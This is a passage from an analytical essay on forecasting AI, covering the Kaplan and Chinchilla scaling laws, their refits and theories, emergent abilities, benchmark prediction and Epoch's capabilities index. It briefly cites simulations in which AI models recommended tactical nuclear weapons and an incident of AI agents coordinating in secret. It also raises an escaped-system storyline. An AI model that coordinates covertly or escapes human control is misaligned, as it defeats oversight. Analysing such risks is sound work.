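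| Star on the die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group, mostly ignorant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Worried group, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the second and third rows are right, the two groups agree about the evidence that AI will cause extinction and disagree only about the evidence that it won't. If the last row is right, they disagree about both. Lohn thinks their beliefs probably did differ, because the worried group gave weight to cases in which more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The arithmetic shows only that the study included too few questions to tell whether the dispute is a misunderstanding. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability but also to ask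 how strong the evidence is on each side.

The formula for probability can give extreme results when there is little evidence. An expert who assigns 1% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0% to evidence against it and 99% to ignorance would get a 100% probability of catastrophe. The formula works on the die because the visible sides are a reasonable sample of all the sides, but nobody knows whether the available evidence about AI is a fair sample of what researchers will eventually learn.

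Combining experts' beliefs is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they are ignorant about everything else, their combined belief is 32%, because the method treats their beliefs as independent evidence. If they instead assign all their remaining belief to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief in a catastrophe is 3% under one standard rule and 4.2% under another. AI experts read many of the same papers, so treating their beliefs as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Lohn describes a different method for that case. He accepts that the choice of method can produce strange and varied results, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' beliefs as of their probabilities.

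The approach is more useful for organising questions than for producing a number. Lohn mentions simulations in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That figure describes how the models behaved in the simulations, but not how real crises would develop or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice. Separating the measured frequency from these unknowns shows what researchers should study next.

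### Costly policies and public reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify the restriction applies here too. Honestly rating confidence as low lets the public know that the case is weak, but doesn't strengthen it. The evidence on ice sheets is also mostly public, whereas AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own progress.

Climate policy relies on low-confidence findings less than the argument suggests. The IPCC has high confidence that warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, by about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. The case for cutting emissions would stand even if ice-sheet instability turned out to be impossible. The uncertain outcomes strengthen that case, because cutting emissions makes them less likely even though nobody can say how likely they are. With AI, people disagree about which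 policies would reduce the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI could increase it.

Supporters of acting at low confidence can reply that requiring high confidence encourages people to overstate theirs. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes the criticism that basing policy on agreed predictions gives people who want action a reason to sound more certain than they are. An advocate who expects low-confidence warnings to be ignored has little reason to admit that a warning is low-confidence.

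They can also reply that many policies are cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends tracking how AI performs on real tasks, how fast algorithms improve and whether new kinds of ability appear. Rules requiring companies to report this information would be useful in all four scenarios and would give the public some of the evidence it lacks. Governments could also announce in advance which findings would lead to stricter and more expensive measures.

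This depends on having enough time between the warning and the harm. A coastal city may have decades. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that uses scenarios to test AI policies, warns that AI could compress years of progress into months and outpace human oversight. If so, governments would have to set their triggers low enough to act on early signs, and would sometimes impose expensive measures that turned out to be unnecessary. That risk seems acceptable for measures they can easily reverse, such as a short delay before a company releases a model, but it is much harder to defend for a long halt to AI development.

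### Limits on how bad it could be

Climate scientists can also say roughly how bad their uncertain outcomes could be. The ice-sheet storyline gives a sea-level rise of close to 2 metres by 2100, rather than 20, because ice takes time to flow and melt. Nobody has a comparable limit for harm from AI. Under Lohn's definitions, a danger that nobody knows anything about has a plausibility of 100%. He expects high plausibility figures to motivate more aggressive policy, but a measure that rises with ignorance would justify action against almost any new technology.

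One reply is that the climate limits are weaker than they look. The IPCC has only medium confidence in its 5°C upper bound for climate sensitivity. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2011 that nobody could estimate climate damage objectively, because the estimate would depend mostly on rare extreme outcomes, and nobody could measure their odds until it was too late to avoid them. Another reply is that not knowing how bad something could be is a reason for more caution.

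Both replies are partly right, but the ice-sheet warning has support that an AI warning lacks. About 125,000 years ago, when the planet was probably 0.5°C to 1.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, the sea was likely 5 to 10 metres higher than today. So ice sheets have shrunk a great deal in a climate not much warmer than today's, though scientists cannot say how quickly. The IPCC also limits its storylines to physically plausible events, which excludes most imaginable disasters.

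A similar standard for AI would require evidence for each step of a storyline. The Hugging Face incident provides some for the early steps, such as AI agents coordinating in secret. There is no such evidence about later steps, such as whether people could regain control of a more capable system that had escaped.

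## Whether scaling laws have a known mechanism

Any storyline about AI starts with more computing power producing better models, and scaling laws are the best-measured part of that step. Since 2020, researchers have substantially revised the laws and proposed several explanations for them. Forecasters would benefit most from an explanation that shows what has to stay the same for a law to keep holding.

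### Two laws that disagreed

For their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They fitted separate formulas for the loss when parameters, data, or compute is the limiting resource.

| Scarce resource | Loss | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
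| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

A petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so the exponents matter most for a forecast. With a compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about 21%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

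Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. By their fit, ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. Developers took a similar approach with GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters but were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

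Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a different formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should be used to train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's recipe gives a model about 150 times larger and 6 or 7 times as much text, while the newer one gives about 32 times as much of each.

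They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test they ran.

### Why the fits differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blame two features of the earlier experiments. First, Kaplan and colleagues trained every model on the same schedule and used its loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. That loss is higher than a run scheduled to end there would reach, because developers reduce the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, towards the end of training. Second, most of the earlier models were small, many with under 100 million parameters. The relation between compute and the best achievable loss curves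 slightly as models grow, so a straight line fitted to small models has a slightly wrong slope for larger ones.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the gap between the two laws to how researchers count parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one. The paper recovers Kaplan's exponent from Chinchilla's formula by leaving out these parameters and looking only at small models.

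Chinchilla's formula also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406 and 0.34 | 482 and 0.35 |
| B and β | 411 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.37 |

The software that fitted the constants in 2022 stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error of about 13% in the data term for a typical dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one key exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

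The published formula implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refitted formula gives about 20, in agreement with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. It also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Gopher's limited number of parameters added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited training text added 0.13, while for Chinchilla each added about 0.08.

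The main advice has held up well since then. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to count the parameters in the original experiments. The counts differ by up to 15%, but the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter with all three. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often have other goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some train a small model on far more text per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

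The two formulas also give different predictions when extended to more compute. For a model with a loss of 1.97, roughly what the refitted formula gives for Chinchilla, Kaplan's exponent predicts that ten times the compute would lower the loss by 11%, to 1.76, which is below the refitted floor of 1.82. The refitted formula reduces only the 0.16 above the floor, by about a third, and so predicts 1.92. The formulas were fitted to different text, so this compares only their shapes. But a formula without a floor must eventually fail, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends would have to level off.

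Kaplan and colleagues correctly predicted that larger training runs would keep lowering the loss, but they were wrong about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They had no theory that would have given them reason to doubt their answer. A curve can fit smoothly over many orders of magnitude and still reflect the training schedule or the way parameters were counted.

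### How much the data leave open

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much ambiguity in the fitted constants affects a forecast. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute required to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, the forecasts would differ by roughly two to three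 and a half years.

Part of this spread comes from poor fitting. The standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%, which better software would fix. But in an artificial example, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

A good fit inside the data is therefore weak evidence of how well a formula predicts outside it. *Skaling* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in one large set of training runs, yet its errors are about two to three times larger outside the fitted range. *Skaling*'s new formula at least halves the error near the data but barely reduces it at the farthest points.

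Developers can make the problem worse by following the advice to train every model on 20 tokens per parameter. Size and data then always rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects, just as production and time are hard to separate in cost curves. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to models with a fixed ratio and tested them on models with other ratios. On those other models, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation on average, and Kaplan's explained only 50%.

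### Dimension, resolution and discrete skills

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed one of the first explanations in 2020. An image or a passage of text contains a great many numbers, but realistic examples may vary in only d independent ways, which researchers call the intrinsic dimension of the data. Suppose a network learns a smooth function over this d-dimensional space by dividing it into small regions and using a straight-line approximation in each. N parameters pay for about N regions, so each region is about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the width, and the squared error with its fourth power, which gives

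loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial problems in which they could control d, and found exponents close to 4/d. For text, d is much harder to measure, and the measured exponents give conflicting estimates of it. Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent implies 11 or 12. Most of the difference comes from whether the formula for the loss includes a floor.

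The two of them then worked with Yasaman Bahri and others on a more general account that divides scaling into regimes. In a variance-limited regime, the model has learned nearly everything it can, and its remaining error comes from random variation due to the finite size of the training sample or the network. If the loss approaches a well-behaved limit as the dataset size D grows, the leading correction to that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D, so the exponent is 1 regardless of the data. In a resolution-limited regime, the model is still learning finer detail, and the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data. Bahri and colleagues found both regimes in trained networks.

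The variance-limited prediction is more secure because it needs few assumptions about the data. But language models don't seem to be in that regime, since their data exponents are about 0.3, far from the predicted 1. Explaining those exponents requires the part of the theory that relies on a dimension nobody can measure well. Much of the later theory has a related weakness, because it describes kernel methods, whose features are fixed in advance, whereas language models learn their features during training.

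Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn skills in discrete units, which they called quanta, and learn the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most useful skill matters with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first n skills still loses something on all the rest, and adding those up gives

remaining loss ∝ n^(−α)

If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law with exponent α. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly. The theory held for artificial problems built from separate skills. For real language models, Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions by the changes they required in the model. They tentatively found that the group frequencies roughly followed the expected power law.

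The theory also links the two exponents in Chinchilla's formula. In its simplest version, a model learns a skill after a fixed number of examples, and the data exponent should be α/(1+α), where α is the size exponent. The refitted size exponent of 0.35 predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the refitted value is 0.37. The constants published in 2022 gave a closer match, with 0.25 predicted and 0.28 fitted, so the fitting error in them made the theory look more accurate. A more elaborate version might do better, but the theory still assumes that the usefulness of skills follows a power law and does not explain why text has that pattern.

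### Theories from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that scaling laws may not require a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained models to predict random walks on graphs, sequences in which the next step depends only on the current position. The loss followed power laws even when the correlations in the data did not. When they trained models on text sampled from simpler and simpler language models, the exponents changed steadily.

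Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from the way language models are built. They combine three results.

- The part of the loss due to limited training falls with the cube root of training time. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, which learns slowly once its predictions become confident.
- The part due to limited width falls in proportion to the width, because a model stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another.
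- The part due to limited depth falls in proportion to the number of layers, because the layers make similar small corrections and their errors average out.

The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. If a developer increases width and depth together, the number of parameters grows with the cube of either, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3). Training time is roughly proportional to data, which gives a scaling of D^(−1/3). Splitting compute equally between parameters and data gives C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute removes about 32% of the loss above the floor.

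These exponents agree well with Chinchilla's data, where the published and refitted values of β fall on either side of one third. They also fit two other families of models. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more checking. They derived their exponents after Chinchilla's were public, and they left out models with too little training, which they don't expect the formula to describe.

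Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the text instead. A model predicts better if it can use words further back, but it can only learn to use them if it has seen enough text to distinguish a real connection from chance. They measured two properties of a body of text. The connection between two tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). (This β is separate from the one in Chinchilla's formula.)

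With P tokens of training text, the random noise in a measured connection is about P^(−1/2). A connection is detectable only when it is stronger than the noise, so the furthest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting that distance into the second formula gives

loss above the minimum ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained small models on different amounts of each dataset and found slopes consistent with both predictions, which used no adjustable constants. They describe theirs as the first theory to predict such an exponent for a modern type of language model on real language.

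This is a real test because the formula could have failed it, but the test has limits. The estimate of γ comes from trained language models, so the prediction is not entirely independent of the models it describes, although several different designs gave similar values. The Wikipedia prediction has an uncertainty of about 18%. The largest useful distance in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can read more than 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions.

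The two theories disagree about whether the exponent depends on the training text. Liu and Gore expect an exponent of one third for any ordinary text, while Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to differ between bodies of text. Ten times the data would remove 54% of the data-related loss with an exponent of one third, but only 35% with 0.185 and 28% with 0.141. However, Cagnetta and colleagues studied models with limited data and ample size and compute, while Liu and Gore studied models that see most text only once. Barkeshli and colleagues found that simpler text changes the exponents, which supports the second view, but their experiments don't show whether that holds for the largest models. This matters for forecasting because developers keep changing what they train on.

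### Predicting where scaling stops

Nobody has predicted a frontier model's scaling exponent before measuring it. Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest, but they used small models and covered only one of the three resources. Theories provide even less insight into where scaling stops.

Kaplan and colleagues made an early attempt to predict where their scaling laws would break down. Their training recipe increased data so slowly that their compute formula eventually predicted a lower loss than their data formula allowed. The two formulas crossed at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and the team expected the laws to fail by then. Two years later, Chinchilla was trained with about 6,700 petaflop-days and 1.4 trillion tokens, but under a different recipe. If data grow with the square root of compute, as in that recipe, the old data formula gives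 a compute exponent of 0.048, close to the compute formula's 0.050. The conflict then nearly disappears, so most of the predicted limit came from allocating too little compute to data.

Cagnetta and colleagues expect their law to fail once the useful distance approaches the longest passage a model can read, but they have not tested it near that scale. Liu and Gore's formula has no end point except the floor. Liu and Gore also think that running out of new text may matter less than people fear, because in their account the loss falls with the number of training steps, and a developer could reuse good text for those steps.

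Climate scientists can rely on energy conservation even in a climate that nobody has observed, because it holds at every temperature. The closest equivalent for scaling is the mathematical fact that no model's average loss can fall below a floor, the entropy of the text (its irreducible unpredictability). But this fact establishes neither the floor's value nor how quickly models approach it. The two fits to Chinchilla's data put the floor at 1.69 and 1.82, a gap about four-fifths as large as the total loss above the floor that the refitted formula predicts for Chinchilla.

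Cagnetta and colleagues' method is closer to how climate scientists add up separately measured feedbacks, but it predicts only the slope. A forecaster would still have to fit the coefficient, and Liu and Gore expect coefficients to change with the data and the model's design. Even a complete theory of loss would not explain how loss relates to useful abilities.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

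The laws above describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success, and on letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Forecasters have much less data on how either scales.

Reinforcement learning has the advantage that researchers usually measure the share of problems solved, rather than loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes an S-shaped curve:

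R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway between R₀ and A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. The same study found that methods that look better with little compute can do worse with a lot.

Other researchers use a simpler law in which the success rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both formulas explain more than 99% of the variation in the fitted data on average. A made-up case shows why these close fits do not help much. In it, the S-shaped curve starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, and the simpler law matches its height and slope at the midpoint.

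| Compute, relative to the midpoint | S-shaped curve | Simple law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 56% | 63% |
| 100 | 60% | 86% |

The simple law passes 100% at about 400 times the midpoint, so it can't hold indefinitely, but measurements between 0.5 and 2 times the midpoint would not show which curve is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the flattening usually begins far beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. It found that extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. Pre-training laws, by comparison, cover millionfold ranges of compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which looks beyond language models, found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute, but notes that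 few such studies exist.

Researchers do understand one kind of scaling with the computation used when a model runs. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But the failure rate averaged over many problems often follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained in 2025 that this happens because some problems are very hard for the model, and these make up most of the remaining failures after many tries.

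If the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. Researchers can estimate the spread of p from relatively few attempts and use it to predict the exponent of the power law.

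This explanation also shows when the law will fail. If no problem has a success chance below one in a thousand, the failure rate will start to fall exponentially after a few thousand attempts. If the model can never solve some of the problems, its success rate will level off. The calculation counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it describes useful performance only where someone can identify the correct attempt, for example by running good tests on a computer program. Letting a model reason for longer in a single attempt is a different process, and no comparable explanation covers it.

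## Whether a model's loss predicts what it can do

A model's loss is an average over a great deal of text, so it can fall smoothly while a particular skill changes abruptly. If a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by 0.000005 from a total of around 2, which is too small a change to see on a loss curve.

A task that takes many correct steps can also go from nearly impossible to routine while accuracy on each step improves gradually. If a task has 50 steps, any mistake causes failure, and mistakes are independent, then a system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

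| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.0014% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability p, the loss on a step is −ln p and the chance of completing the task is e^(−50 × loss per step). Each time the loss per step halves, the new chance of success is the square root of the old one, so a model that starts at 0.5% goes to 7%, then 27%, then 52%.

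Neither assumption holds for real systems. Mistakes tend to cluster on harder tasks, and a system that checks its work can undo some of them. A system that gets 90% of steps right but corrects nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right, so better checking alone could raise its success rate on a 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They plotted published test scores for several families of models against training compute. On some tasks the scores stayed near chance across several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and numbers of four or five digits at 175 billion. They concluded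 that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considers whether the scoring caused the sudden jumps in models' scores. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. But this improvement could not be used to predict the size at which the scores would rise. A lack of partial credit for multi-step answers could not explain all the jumps either, because some occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

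Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the choice of score. They tested four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models sometimes gave perfect answers, and more often than chance. A short test can easily miss such rare successes, since a model with a 0.5% success rate will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time.

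More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. The jumps disappeared for LaMDA, a family of Google models, when Schaeffer and his co-authors switched to the Brier score, which gives credit for assigning more probability to the right answer. They also deliberately made image classifiers that improved smoothly with size seem to acquire an ability suddenly, by giving credit only for labeling several images in a row correctly.

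This is good evidence that many reported jumps reflected smooth improvement underneath. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models, but the paper itself says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Which score to use also depends on what people want to know. Partial credit for an almost correct sum helps a forecaster see progress, but someone worried about a cyberattack wants to know when a model can complete one, which calls for an all-or-nothing score. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows gradual progress, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested in 2026.

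### Predicting test scores

Whether the early part of a curve predicts the rest matters more to a forecaster than whether the curve is smooth. Owen (2024) tested this by estimating each model's loss from its size and training data, fitting an S-shaped curve between loss and test score, and then predicting the scores of larger models left out of the fit. The data covered 36 model sizes in 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). Across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions were off by 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks. More than half of the tasks were predictable to within 10%, but predictions for a minority were far off, especially for multiple-choice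 tasks.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found one reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model assigns a probability to each option, and the test counts the most probable option as its answer. A model that gives the right answer 40% and each of three wrong answers 20% is marked correct. If it instead gave one wrong answer the remaining 60%, it would be marked incorrect, although its loss on the right answer would be the same. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model divides its probability among the wrong answers.

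They followed this question by question for five families of models on twelve tests. On the science test ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong. The Brier score did not restore the correlation, so a score without jumps can still track compute poorly. They expect shifts among the wrong answers to remain after averaging, but Owen's errors were smaller on averages, which suggests that at least some of the noise cancels out.

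Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted models' performance from their scores on standard tests instead of from compute. They compared 77 public models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The most important, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then used curves fitted to the 47 weaker models to predict the scores of the 30 stronger ones. On four tasks from the list of emergent abilities, they could often predict where scores would rise sharply using only models that did slightly better than chance. They also predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks, which take many rounds of action, from weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024, tested them on 20 newer models that September, and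 report that the predictions held up.

This is the best evidence against the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but it is not a forecast from compute. To predict how a strong model does on one task, Ruan and colleagues need its results on other tests, so the model must already be trained. Predictions from compute alone were much worse, because model families differ greatly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Within a single family, the general-ability number rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a developer who keeps the same training recipe can forecast further than an outsider.

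Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, also found that the usual power laws for loss could not accurately model scores on particular tasks. They predict a model's loss on the task, then convert that loss into a score.

Later tests have been encouraging within limits. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports predictions of accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute used in the fit, with an average error below 3 points. However, the researchers excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit because the results were too noisy, and their largest runs used only about an eighth of the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve against loss,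 whatever the model's size or the way its developers reused and expanded the training data. On tests of school mathematics, trivia and programming, the models scored near chance, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about scores that are still near chance, where the question of emergence arises.

Predicting what the best commercial models can do is harder, because training after pre-training can change scores a great deal without changing pre-training compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. Most leading developers also no longer publish their training compute, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and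 then uses that rating to predict how well the model does as an agent. It forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with a simple set-up would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best agents would score 87%. The 33-point difference comes from the tools and effort that people put into the agent, which a loss curve leaves out.

### How Epoch builds its capabilities index

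Individual tests also go out of date quickly. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and a year or two later strong models all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and tests on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one a full unit above scores 88%.

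Ho and colleagues fitted all three quantities at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test had a score, but the fit works because different models took overlapping sets of tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B allow a comparison across all three. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to zero and its α to 1. The public index rescales the result to make it easier to read.

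The fit did not use dates or compute, so the method does not build in a trend. The capability of the best models still rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise is steady enough for a short forecast, but its pace has changed. A trend line with one break gives a rate of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers then adopted reasoning models.

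Training compute explains less than half of the rise. In three families of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added an average of 0.39 units. If compute grows fourfold a year, it contributes about 0.23 units a year. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 units a year to better algorithms, although their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. Someone who knew next year's training compute exactly would still have to extrapolate most of the gain.

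In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually use the index to detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but they also detected accelerations in 38% of simulations that had none. Short-run changes like the one METR measured at Anthropic therefore need support from other evidence.

A single capability score can miss differences between a model's abilities. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability score predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A dangerous ability could also be stronger or weaker than the score predicts. In a plain average of 38 tests, a jump of 60 points on one test moves the average by 1.6 points. The index is not a plain average, but its fit would also treat much of such a jump as an outlier. The index leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and an ability that nobody has written a test for cannot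 affect it.

### What forecasters can claim in advance

Average performance across many tests is the safest thing to forecast. With an error of about 6 points, as in Owen's work, forecasters can predict it for models trained with ten times as much compute, or about 20 months ahead if compute grows fourfold a year, provided that training methods do not change much. An unexpected improvement in methods would make the forecast too low, as happened with reasoning models.

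Forecasts for a specific benchmark become useful only once scores have risen above the bottom of the curve. If a model scores 1% on a 100-question test and one with ten times the compute scores 2%, an S-shaped curve through these points reaches 50% at about 3.4 million times the first model's compute. If the second model had answered one more question correctly, the curve would reach 50% at about 13,000 times the first model's compute.

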